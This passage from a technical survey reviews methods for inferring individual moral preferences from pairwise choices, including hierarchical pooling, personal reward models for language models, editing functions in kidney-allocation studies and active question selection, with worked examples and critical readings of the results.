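Another check used response times, which had played no part in fitting the model. Kim and colleagues took 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States and excluded responses that took more than two minutes, since people could leave the page and come back. From the fitted weights, they calculated each respondent's probability p of swerving in each dilemma. They measured certainty as the distance between p and 0.5, so p = 0.95 gives 0.45 and p = 0.55 gives 0.05. Respondents answered faster when certainty was high.

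We would expect this if score differences reflect how hard a choice feels. But a model with the same weights for everybody would also distinguish many easy dilemmas from hard ones, so the result is weak evidence that the individual weights are right. Easy dilemmas may also be quicker to read, for instance because they have fewer characters, and Kim and colleagues do not separate reading time from the difficulty of the choice.

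They suggested using response times to fit the model, and a follow-up did so. Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, model a decision as noisy evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds. The person's weights on the features determine how fast and in which direction it builds. They trained the model on 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents and report that it predicts both choices and response times. If so, response times could provide some information about strength of preference that the choice alone does not. A quick answer would suggest a large difference between the two scores, and a slow answer that goes against a person's other choices might be a mistake.

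### When the group misleads

Partial pooling improves estimates on average, but it makes some people's estimates worse. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) examines when this happens. Pooling is most likely to help a person whose own estimate is noisy and whose true value is near the group's centre. It is most likely to hurt when the person's own estimate is precise or their true value is far from the centre.

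With the weighted average above, the dividing line is easy to calculate. Pooling lowers the expected squared error for a person exactly when

(true weight − group mean)² < 2 × between-person variance + error variance.

In the example with error variance 1.0, the right-hand side is 1.5, so pooling helps people whose true weight is within about 1.2 of the group mean. In a normal population with variance 0.25, that is nearly 99 per cent of people, and the average squared error falls from 1.0 to 0.2. For a person whose true weight is 3.0, however, the expected squared error rises from 1.0 to 2.6. With error variance 0.1, people's own answers are more reliable, and pooling increases the expected error for about 12 per cent of people.

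The model therefore estimates an unusual person's values as more conventional than they are, especially when the person has answered few questions. Eight answers aren't enough to tell whether an unusual pattern reflects conviction or a series of mistakes, and the model favors the second explanation. That explanation is usually right, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate the model is for people with rare views. A later section considers what happens to minorities when learned models decide for everyone.

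The assumption of a bell curve may also be wrong. For example, three quarters of a population might have a weight of +2 on saving the young, and the other quarter a weight of −2. With logistic choice, members of each camp follow their preference in 88 per cent of dilemmas between one young and one old person. The mean weight is 1 and the variance is 3, but nobody has a weight near 1. If a new respondent saves the old person twice, a model with a single bell curve of that mean and variance predicts a probability of about 68 per cent that they will do so a third time. A model with two camps gives a 95 per cent probability that the respondent belongs to the smaller one, and predicts 84 per cent. The bell-curve model needs more answers to reach a similar prediction.

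Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow for several groups, each with its own norm, but their learner can observe each person's group. Visible labels may not help much with moral views, since demographic data barely predicted preferences in the Moral Machine. Groups of people who share moral views could cut across all the usual demographic categories.

A mixture model infers the camps from the answers. *MiCRo* (2025) does this for judgements about language-model responses, using a mixture of K Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores. It starts from the finding that a single scoring function systematically fits a diverse population badly. *MiCRo* assigns each comparison to a hidden camp, with probabilities that depend on the user's prompt. For predicting individuals, it makes more sense to assign each person to a camp, so that every new answer helps to identify it, as in the example with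 two camps. The analyst must also decide how many camps to allow, since allowing too few merges small camps into larger ones and allowing too many leaves each with too little data.

### Personal reward models

Researchers working on language models have since faced the same shortage of answers per person. Developers train these systems with a reward model, which scores possible responses to a prompt. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model to pairwise comparisons pooled from all users. A personal reward model instead scores responses for a single user, who will rarely supply more than a few comparisons.

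*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) models a user's reward as a weighted sum of base functions that all users share. The weights correspond to a respondent's weight vector in the Moral Machine studies, but a neural network learns the base functions from many users' comparisons, whereas Kim and colleagues wrote their features by hand. For a new user, the method keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the weights, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero rather than towards the group's typical weights.

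In a study with real people, Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to choose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. They used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights. For the last 15 prompts, one response came from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and the other was a version of that response adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6. Adapting responses using 15 answers produced a real improvement, but the study did not compare these responses with ones adapted to somebody else's weights or to the average volunteer's. Some of the adaptations may have been changes that most people like.

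Shenfeld and colleagues ran most of their other tests on language models that played the part of users, because few datasets contain several people's judgements of the same pair of responses. Each simulated user had two traits, such as a taste for short answers, chosen from seven pairs of opposites. With five answers from each user, the method beat a single shared model, and separate models for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do equally well. These users suit the method because they were designed to differ in a few simple ways.

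Results for a larger number of real people are much less impressive. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses shared base functions, but adds a learned set of starting weights common to all users. Training repeatedly adapts these weights to some of a user's comparisons, tests the result on the user's other comparisons, and changes the starting weights so that the next adaptation works better. A new user's weights begin at the learned values and are adjusted slightly towards the user's own answers. The starting weights serve the same purpose as Kim and colleagues' group mean, though the method has no covariance matrix to determine how far each weight should move.

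Cai and colleagues tested several methods on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talk to language models and mark the responses they prefer. They kept 1,287 users, with about six conversations each.

| Method | Held-out accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| One pooled model for everybody | 64.4% |
| PAL, which describes users as blends of a few typical profiles | 61.5% |
| Cai and colleagues' method, best version | 65.3% |
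| The same method with an older underlying model | 64.9% |

The pooled model appears to use the older underlying model too, so the fair comparison is 64.9 with 64.4 per cent, a gain of half a point. None of the study's six rival personalised models clearly beat the pooled one on these data. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights independently, without the learned starting point, accuracy dropped to about 63 per cent. With so few answers per user, fitting one model to everyone worked better than fitting each person separately, and partial pooling did slightly better than either.

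Cai and colleagues also used a second dataset, in which 40 people judged summaries of Reddit posts, with at least 50 comparisons per person for fitting. With the older underlying model, their method reached 68.8 per cent in one setting, against 67.8 for the pooled model, which is a larger gain but still only one point.

The method's reported accuracy for the tenth of PRISM users it predicts worst is about 38 per cent, lower than coin tosses would achieve. Much of this could be luck, although it also fits the theoretical prediction that pooling harms unusual people. If each user had ten test comparisons and the method predicted every user with 65 per cent accuracy, the lowest tenth would still score about 37 per cent by chance. A fairer test would identify the badly predicted users on one set of answers and measure the method's accuracy for them on another.

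More recent methods try to make up for the missing answers in other ways. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives every user the same prior, with equal expected weight on each of several existing reward functions, and updates it with the user's comparisons. The method needs no population data, but its prior contains no information about what people typically want. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so the method also can't represent a user who dislikes something that one of the functions rewards.

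*PerSPL* (2026) adds a pool of responses that nobody has judged. The current model predicts how each user would judge them, and training continues on both these predictions and the user's real comparisons. Comparisons only determine differences between scores for the same prompt, so they don't show how a response compares with responses to other prompts. *PerSPL* therefore subtracts each pair's mean score from both scores before using them to label single responses. Because the extra labels come from the model's own predictions, further training can reinforce any errors it has learned about the user from the real comparisons.

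## Which features count and how people combine them

Noothigattu et al. and Kim et al. both fix the list of features in advance and score an outcome by a weighted sum. A weighted sum assumes that each additional unit of a feature counts equally, so a second dependent adds as much as the first. It also assumes that a feature's weight doesn't depend on the values of the other features. If either assumption is false for a respondent, even the best weights will mispredict some of that respondent's choices, and more answers or better priors won't fix this.

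### What people say they do

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* by asking 20 people in the United States how they decide. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about patients should matter, then made three pairwise comparisons and explained their choices. Each patient had six features: years of life gained from the transplant, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and serious crimes.

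Half of the interviewees used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. Several considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had told them was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Most interviewees ignored working hours. Some also ignored features they cared about when the two patients differed only slightly on them.

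Weights also changed with context. Two interviewees said that child dependents matter only if the children, or the patient, are young. The profiles didn't give the children's ages, so the feature list was inadequate as well as the rule. A third interviewee gave waiting time more weight in one of two comparisons because the patients in that one were closer on everything else. In difficult cases, eight people decided by one prominent feature, while four gave each patient points and compared the totals.

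Some of these habits are easy to accommodate. If a person treats dependents as yes or no, the analyst can replace the count with a feature for having any dependents. Rules about closeness are harder. One interviewee put years of life first and looked at dependents only when two patients were close on years. Suppose that "close" means within five years, and take three invented patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
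|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A beats B because they are close on years and A has more dependents. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because C would gain eight more years than A. No scores can reproduce these choices, since A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Adding features or changing the weights doesn't help, because the random utility model gives each patient a score that doesn't depend on the other patient.

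The interviews are weaker evidence about how often such rules affect choices. People may explain a choice by a rule they did not use. Keswani and colleagues also selected two of the three comparisons because respondents in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them, and people may simplify more when a case is hard. When the interviewers described five decision strategies, many interviewees said weighting features and adding them up came closest to their own, though they could not give exact weights. So a weighted sum could still predict most of their choices.

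### Finding what a weighted sum leaves out

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) propose finding the terms a simple model lacks by comparing it with a neural network. They don't rely on the simple model's worst errors because, in a dataset as large as the Moral Machine, many of those errors come from noise in the answers. The network is trained on the same choices, with few restrictions on the rule it can learn. A researcher looks for a pattern in the dilemmas where the two models differ most, adds a term for it to the simple model, and refits. The process can stop when the simple model predicts about as well as the network.

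The reason for using the network is a short piece of algebra. Let f be the true choice tendency in a dilemma, g the simple model's prediction, and y = f + ε the observed data, where the noise ε has variance σ². Then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The first term on the right is the error worth correcting, and the second is noise. If the network's prediction replaces y, the noise term is replaced by the network's own error plus a term that depends on how the two models' errors correlate. More data reduces the network's error but not the noise in individual answers, so with enough data the network is a better guide than those answers to the error worth correcting. Agrawal and colleagues could not observe when this happened, and assumed it was when the network began to predict better than the simple model.

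The study used 15.2 million Moral Machine judgements in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Its simple model had a weight for each of the 20 character types, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. The model's prediction was furthest from the data in a dilemma where 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted 11.5 per cent and the neural network 16.8. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of respondents chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4 per cent figure was probably an error in the data, and changing the model to explain it would have made the model worse.

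The disagreements with the network were more useful. In many of them, the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one such dilemma, 30 per cent of respondents let the car kill the human. The network predicted 27 per cent, but the simple model predicted 70 per cent because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals. They then added five more contrasts: young and old, fit and fat, more and fewer characters, women and men, and high and low status.

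Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as doctors or pregnant women against other people, and split age into separate comparisons of children, adults and old people. The last rounds added combinations of two or three conditions, such as a choice between humans and animals in which the car is heading for the humans and they are crossing illegally.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
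| With penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Together, the added terms improved accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, about a third of the gain from the two simple penalties. The weighted sum is therefore a good approximation on average, even though it gets some kinds of dilemma badly wrong. There was also little accuracy left to gain, because people answer the same dilemma differently. Even predicting the most common answer to each dilemma would be right only 80.4 per cent of the time, and that figure is optimistic because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it from the same answers they used to test it.

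Agrawal and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check patterns they had found. In choices between a human and a dog, respondents saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. The model had needed a separate term for this because its rule favouring humans did not extend to criminals.

Another experiment tested additivity more directly. Respondents chose whether to save a child or an old person, and made the same choice with an adult added to each side. In the simple model the two adults cancel out, so the choice should stay the same. It did when the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the child's side was crossing illegally, adding the adults made respondents less willing to save that side, and the change was significant in three of four tests. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children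 for crossing illegally but hold adults responsible. A penalty for each pedestrian crossing illegally, as in Kim and colleagues' features, would produce the same effect, but it would also make respondents less willing to save the old person's side when that side was crossing illegally, and there was little sign of this.

In the third experiment, the effect of a missing crossing signal depended on who was in the car's path. Respondents saved women and athletes at a rate halfway between those for legal and illegal crossing, but they treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally.

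The model pools everyone's answers, so none of this shows what rule any individual uses. If some people always put humans first and others care mostly about legality, the pooled answers will contain interactions even if each person uses a weighted sum.

### Learning how one person reads each feature

Testing individuals requires many answers from each person. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used kidney-allocation data from 55 people who had answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days. Removing repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks left about 383 answers from each of 15 people in one study and 330 from each of 40 in another.

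Their model replaces each weight with an editing function, which turns a feature's value into points. With aᵢ for option a's value on feature i, the model is

P(a over b) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)]),

where σ is the logistic curve and hᵢ is the person's editing function for feature i. The weighted sum is the special case hᵢ(x) = wᵢx. A person who only asks whether a patient has dependents might have h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1 and h(2) = 1. If the person ignores a feature, its function is flat.

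The model can let weights change with context by using a different set of functions for each value of one chosen feature. For example, years of life gained might earn points only for patients without dependents. Cousins and colleagues choose the context feature by testing each candidate feature on answers set aside from the training data. They also require that each editing function either never falls or never rises as its feature increases.

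They derive this form from four assumptions about choice probabilities. First, swapping the two options' positions doesn't affect the choice. Second, the probability of choosing a over c is a continuous function of the probabilities of choosing a over b and b over c. Third, for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that it would be chosen over with that probability. Fourth, the effect of changing two features together can be worked out from the effects of changing each alone. The first three assumptions imply that each option has a single score, and the fourth makes that score a sum with one term per feature. They relax the fourth assumption for the version with context.

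Cousins and colleagues say that their assumption about a, b and c does not by itself imply a single underlying score, but their theorem derives one from it and their other assumptions. Their model therefore cannot reproduce the cycle among patients A, B and C, which arises when someone looks at dependents only if years are close, as one interviewee did. They acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate the assumptions, and leave open whether an AI system should copy how people actually decide or an idealised version of it.

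Cousins and colleagues fitted each person's model on 70 per cent of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. They also simulated five decision-makers, each answering 1,000 comparisons, using rules taken from the interviews.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with logistic choice | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Editing functions (cross-entropy version) | 90% | 90% | 89% |
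| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

(The weighted sum here is the linear Bradley–Terry model. The paper gives the name "Bradley–Terry" to a version that computes scores with a neural network, which reached 90, 78 and 77 per cent.)

For real people, editing functions improved on the weighted sum by at most one point, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about five or six points. They helped more with the simulated people, whose rules the researchers had designed to include thresholds and similar shortcuts. The exception was a simulated person who counts how many features favour each patient. That rule can produce cycles, so a single score may not be able to express it.

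The small gain for real people does not prove that they weigh and add, because two quite different rules can agree on almost every answer. In the first study, patients have zero, one or two dependents. A yes-or-no rule differs most from a weighted sum when one patient has one dependent and the other has two. If the three numbers are equally common, only two comparisons in nine are of this kind, and even then the error changes the prediction only if the other features nearly balance.

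Cousins and colleagues favour editing functions mainly because people can inspect them. In one participant's fitted functions, having any dependents mattered much more than how many, crimes hardly mattered, and years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. This model predicted 78 per cent of the participant's held-out answers, compared with 76 for the weighted sum and 70 for a decision tree. The weighted sum showed which features were important, but not the threshold for dependents or how the importance of years of life changed with them. Inspection is useful where nobody can check a decision against a correct answer, as in allocating kidneys. But the two-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence that the participant reasoned this way, and Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still need to test how well people understand and trust such models.

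Copying a person's rule faithfully also isn't always desirable. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Cousins and colleagues give the example of shortcuts people take when tired. They suggest using the fitted functions to detect such a shortcut and replace it with a rule the person considers more appropriate.

### Why a wrong rule can predict better

A richer rule has more numbers to estimate. In the first kidney study, each patient has four features with three possible values each. A weighted sum needs four numbers. Editing functions need eight, two for each feature, because only the differences between a feature's three values matter. With one context feature, the total rises to 20, because each of the other three features needs two numbers in each of three contexts, and two more numbers place the contexts relative to one another. Giving every possible patient a separate score would take 80.

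Each additional number makes the fitted model more sensitive to accidents in the answers. In ordinary regression, the expected squared error is roughly

error from the wrong form + (noise variance × numbers estimated / answers).

Choice models behave similarly, though the formula is not exact for them. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and the error from the wrong form is 0.05 for a weighted sum, 0.01 for editing functions and 0 for editing functions with context. These figures are invented, but they show how the best rule changes with the number of answers:

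| Answers | Weighted sum (4 numbers) | Editing functions (8) | Editing functions with context (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

With 20 answers, the only fully correct rule predicts worst, and the rule with the wrong form predicts best. The correct rule predicts best only with many answers.

Agrawal and colleagues observed this pattern in the Moral Machine data. Their simple models predicted well even from small samples and hardly improved as the samples grew. The neural network, with over three thousand parameters, did poorly on small samples and overtook the simple models only on large ones. In the kidney data, the flexible methods mostly did worse than the weighted sum, even with more than 200 training answers per person.

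Sensible restrictions can reduce the amount of data a richer rule needs. When Cousins and colleagues trained on only 10 to 100 answers, their model reached high accuracy faster than its rivals, although the improvement was clear mainly for the simulated people. Requiring that editing functions never change direction probably helped, because it excludes many curves that would only fit noise. Kim and colleagues had just eight training answers per person, which was too few to learn each individual's thresholds and interactions without relying heavily on the group's data.

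### An answer that counts against the chosen option

A rule that is too simple can also respond wrongly to the answers it receives. An added answer in favour of an option should raise that option's score, or at least not lower it. Models that score options by their features can violate this property, which is a form of monotonicity.

Suppose three patients differ only in their number of dependents. A has one, B has two and C has none. A respondent who treats dependents as yes or no sees no difference between A and B, and happens to pick A. The model has a single weight w on the number of dependents, with logistic choice and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Before the answer, the estimate of w is 0, so all three patients score 0. After it, the most probable value of w is −0.40, which makes one dependent score higher than two.

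| Patient | Dependents | Score before | Score after choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.40 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The respondent chose A, but A's score went down. The model now predicts a 60 per cent chance that the respondent would give the kidney to C rather than A, although this respondent would prefer A for having a dependent. A better prior would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the group's mean weight were 0.5, the same answer would reduce w from 0.5 to 0, and A's score would still fall.

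The answer either helps A against B or leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the gap shrank, the new weights would fit the added answer worse than the old weights did. They would also fit the earlier answers and the prior no better, since the old weights were already the best fit to those. The old weights would then still be the best fit overall, so the weights would not have changed. The damage is to comparisons with third options, because the answer changes a weight that A shares with everyone else.

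Giving each number of dependents its own score avoids the problem in this example. With the same prior on each score, the answer raises A to 0.34, lowers B to −0.34 and leaves C at 0. But an answer about one and two dependents then provides no information about patients with three. Sharing weights lets a model generalise to cases nobody has judged, but it also lets an answer count against the option the respondent chose. This is a serious defect if people's answers serve as votes, since someone could help an option more by not answering.

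### Taking features from language

All the models so far depend on researchers to list the features. That is manageable for the cases about cars and kidneys, which researchers wrote themselves, but ordinary moral problems come as text in which any detail might matter. Language models can propose features for such problems.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) start from the judgements and look for features that explain them. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. The 101 participants judged scenarios individually rather than in pairs. Each marked about 50 scenarios as deserving blame, support or neither, which gives about 17 judgements per scenario.

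For each kind of action, the COMETH system groups scenarios that received similar proportions of the three answers. A new scenario joins the closest group if its proportions are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new group. COMETH merges groups that become nearly identical. A language model then describes what the scenarios in each group have in common, using yes-or-no features such as "late at night". The system learns a weight for each feature in each group, uses the weights to assign a scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common judgement.

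COMETH matched the majority judgement in about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with about 30 per cent when Morlat and colleagues simply asked the same language models for a judgement. That baseline is very weak, since random guessing among the three possible answers would match about a third of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because COMETH had learned from human judgements of these actions and the prompted models had not.

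The extracted features also need checking. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The features include "armed attacker", although the stranger is not described as armed. The groups are also uncertain because each scenario has only 17 judgements. By a standard approximation, a scenario that truly belongs to a group would fail the similarity test by chance about 13 per cent of the time, though merging corrects some of these mistakes. The method does capture that participants supported some killings and blamed others, which a fixed weight on "killing" would miss. But it predicts majority views and does not estimate any individual's values.

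*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses language models to learn individual preferences from pairwise comparisons. A language encoder turns each option into a list of 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate a weight for each from 20 answers. To find a shorter list, another language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into ten dimensions. For everyday moral dilemmas, these included moral integrity, social harmony, respect for tradition and privacy. The model then judges which options rank higher on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best matches the ranking. This gives each option ten named features, and the usual logistic model can estimate a person's weight for each one.

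Their preregistered experiment on moral dilemmas had 450 participants. Each made 20 choices about which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". One group only chose. After each choice, people in the other two groups saw three statements of what the model inferred about their preferences. One of these groups could affirm or remove each statement, and the other could change how strong a like or dislike each statement described.

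The method averages a person's responses to these statements into a set of suggested weights, and penalises fitted weights for differing from the suggested ones. The suggested weights serve the same purpose as the group mean in a hierarchical model, but come from the person's own corrections instead of other people's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared models by predicting each of a person's choices from that person's other choices.

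| Group | Comparison | Gain in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only (153 people) | Ten named dimensions against ten random ones | 8.1 points |
| Affirm or remove (146 people) | Named dimensions with feedback against without | 4.5 points |
| Change the strength (151 people) | Named dimensions with feedback against without | 2.3 points |

A harder baseline to beat than random dimensions is the ten dimensions along which the options' texts vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without naming them. The named dimensions captured only about 15 per cent of the variation between options, when the maximum possible was about 26 per cent, yet they predicted choices at least as well as those ten. So a good deal of what distinguishes the texts has little to do with people's choices, and the language model was fairly good at picking out the part that is relevant.

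Feedback helped most when the model had seen few choices, so it is promising for cases where people answer only a few questions. But the gains in the table depend on settings that Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned by cross-validation after the experiment, because the original settings gave the feedback too much influence. Seeing the model's inferences may also have led people to make choices that fit them better, which would make those choices easier to predict. The experiment did not test whether feedback improves a model that already learns from other participants.

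People's approval of the inferences is not a reliable sign that the inferences are accurate. In a parallel 449-participant experiment on films, affirming and removing statements did not improve predictions (the estimated effect was a loss of 0.7 points), but participants clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback.

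## How many questions to ask, and which

The Moral Machine picks each respondent's 13 dilemmas without using their earlier answers. Someone who has just saved a group of people over a group of pets will get a second dilemma of the same kind, and the second answer will probably add little. Researchers who run their own surveys can choose questions more carefully, based on whether they want to predict one person or describe a population. Predicting one person requires enough answers from that person to estimate all the weights, while describing a population requires far fewer from each person, because thousands of people can each answer a different question.

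### Choosing the next question for one person

The usual way to ask fewer questions is active learning. The software starts with a probability distribution over weight vectors, which represents how plausible each one is before the person answers anything. It calculates how much each possible comparison can be expected to reduce the uncertainty, asks the one with the largest expected reduction, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

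This example describes kidney patients by two features, the years of life gained from a transplant and the number of dependents, and allows only three weight vectors. A respondent who cares only about years has weights of 0.3 per year and 0 per dependent. One who cares about both has 0.3 and 1.5, and one who cares only about dependents has 0 and 1.5. All three are equally likely at first. The next table gives the probability, with logistic choice, that each kind of respondent picks patient X over patient Y, and the information the answer would provide.

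| Patient X compared with Y | Years only | Both | Dependents only | Information, round 1 | Information, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 more years, 2 fewer dependents | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.73 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 10 more years, 4 fewer dependents | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.73 bits | 0.73 bits |
| 10 more years, same dependents | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 1 more year, same dependents | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.004 bits | under 0.001 bits |

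The information in a question is

H(average p) − average of H(p),

where p is the probability of choosing X under each weight vector, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how unpredictable an answer is, from 0 bits for a certainty to 1 bit for a coin toss. The first term is the unpredictability of the answer now. The second is the unpredictability that would remain if we already knew the weights, and only the difference between them can teach us anything. For the first question, the average p is 0.67, so the first term is 0.92. The second term is 0.19, which leaves 0.73.

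The first two questions tie, so suppose the software asks the first one and the respondent picks X. The software multiplies the three starting probabilities, each one third, by 0.998, 0.95 and 0.05 respectively, then rescales them. This gives 50 per cent for "years only", 48 for "both" and 2 for "dependents only". Asking the first question again would add little information, because the two likely weight vectors predict the same answer. The second question distinguishes between them, so the software asks it next.

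An answer can be hard to predict and still reveal little, as the last question shows. In round 1 the respondent has a 55 per cent chance of picking X, but nearly all of the unpredictability comes from noise. A simpler form of active learning asks about the pair whose scores are closest under the current best estimate. With the average weights of 0.2 per year and 1 per dependent, the scores differ by 0.2 in the last question and by 2 in each of the others, so this rule would choose the least useful question of the four. The rule works better when people answer without noise, because their answer about a nearly tied pair then shows which side of the tie their weights are on.

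Each answer to a pairwise question provides at most one bit of information, however well the software chooses the question. Placing each of 22 independent weights in one of four equally likely ranges takes two bits per weight, or 44 bits in total, so the respondent must answer at least 44 questions on average. Fourteen answers can be enough only if other information has already ruled out most of the possibilities, as a group distribution does in partial pooling.

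### When chosen questions beat random ones

The software chooses questions well only if its assumptions about the respondent are roughly right. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) doubt that such assumptions hold for moral judgements. They cite kidney-allocation data from ten daily sessions, in which many participants' estimated weights changed from one session to the next. On some repeated questions, participants also departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

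To see how much this would reduce accuracy, they simulated people who break the assumptions. Most simulated people scored options by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features. Each feature ran from 1 to 10, and the weights were drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Each person answered up to 50 comparisons. The software then fitted a weighted sum to the answers, and the researchers measured its accuracy on 1,000 further comparisons, averaging over 50 people per setting. They compared choosing questions at random with using the Bayesian method in the example above and with using the simpler close-call rule.

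In one set of tests, people changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some began to use only their most important feature, as people might when they get tired. Others moved to a single random feature, from one feature to all of them, or to unrelated weights. Before the change, both active methods always beat random questions. Afterwards, the result depended on the number of features and the timing of the change. With five features, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 10 further answers when people had simplified early, and within 20 when they had switched to unrelated weights. With ten features and a later change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the survey. Fitting outdated answers harms every method, but active learning has also used its questions to refine details of weights that the person no longer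 holds.

Assuming the wrong form of model had a milder effect. Some simulated people followed a short decision tree, such as one that favoured any patient over 50, however old. After 30 questions, the Bayesian method did slightly better than random questions with many features and similarly or worse with few. Active learning kept its advantage when people combined only a few pairs of features or used only a few features that the software couldn't see. As these departures from the model grew, every method became less accurate and the advantage shrank.

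The effect of noise depended on where it entered. When Keswani and colleagues added random noise to the difference between two scores, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, even at high noise levels. With a standard deviation of 2, it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The close-call rule lost its advantage as noise increased, as expected from the example. But when the weights fluctuated from question to question, at almost every noise level neither method beat random questions.

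The two noise scales aren't comparable, though. If feature values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, noise of 2 on the score difference reverses roughly one answer in ten for people with five to ten features. That is at the low end of how often the kidney participants changed their answers to repeated questions. Setting the noise to 1 for fluctuating weights adds noise of about 4 to a typical score difference and reverses about one answer in five or six. The amount of noise, rather than its source, may therefore explain some of the difference between the two results.

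These simulations are good evidence that active learning can fail in these ways, but weak evidence of how often it would fail with real respondents. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random questions. Among the remedies they suggest is giving early answers less weight if a researcher expects people's views to settle during the survey. They also suggest comparing active learning with a fixed list of comparisons that were informative about earlier respondents, which is a tougher baseline than random questions. Such a list would be a sensible default for a short survey, since it uses knowledge of the population and doesn't depend on anyone's first few answers.

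### Adding ratings to comparisons

Researchers can also vary the type of question. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with ratings of single items. Its model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item whose score the model learns from the data, so both kinds of answer inform the same scores. A favourable rating is evidence that the item scores above the imaginary one, and an unfavourable rating is evidence that it scores below.

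The researchers tested the model on synthetic data with 100 items and a fixed budget of effort. When a comparison and a rating took the same effort, and they judged the estimates by their ordinary correlation with the true scores, mixing the two gave no benefit. Comparisons alone did slightly better than ratings alone or an even split.

Mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone, in a setting that favoured mixing. Each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items had far higher scores than the rest, and the accuracy measure gave most of the weight to high-scoring items. The software collected ratings first and used them to pick promising items for the comparisons. In one test with the largest budget, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either type of question alone and over 0.9 for a mix. The division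 of the budget hardly mattered, as long as each type got at least a tenth.

That budget was 100,000 units for 100 items, and each comparison used eight units. Spending half of it on each type would allow 50,000 ratings, or 500 per item, so the result is weak evidence about a person who answers 14 questions. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that asking one user to rate the same item repeatedly is unrealistic. Part of the gain also comes from using ratings to direct comparisons towards the top items, which the comparisons-only condition could not do. Ratings might still help a kidney programme find the best match in a long list of patients, but a car choosing between two bad outcomes doesn't need a precise ranking of the best ones.

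### One answer from each person

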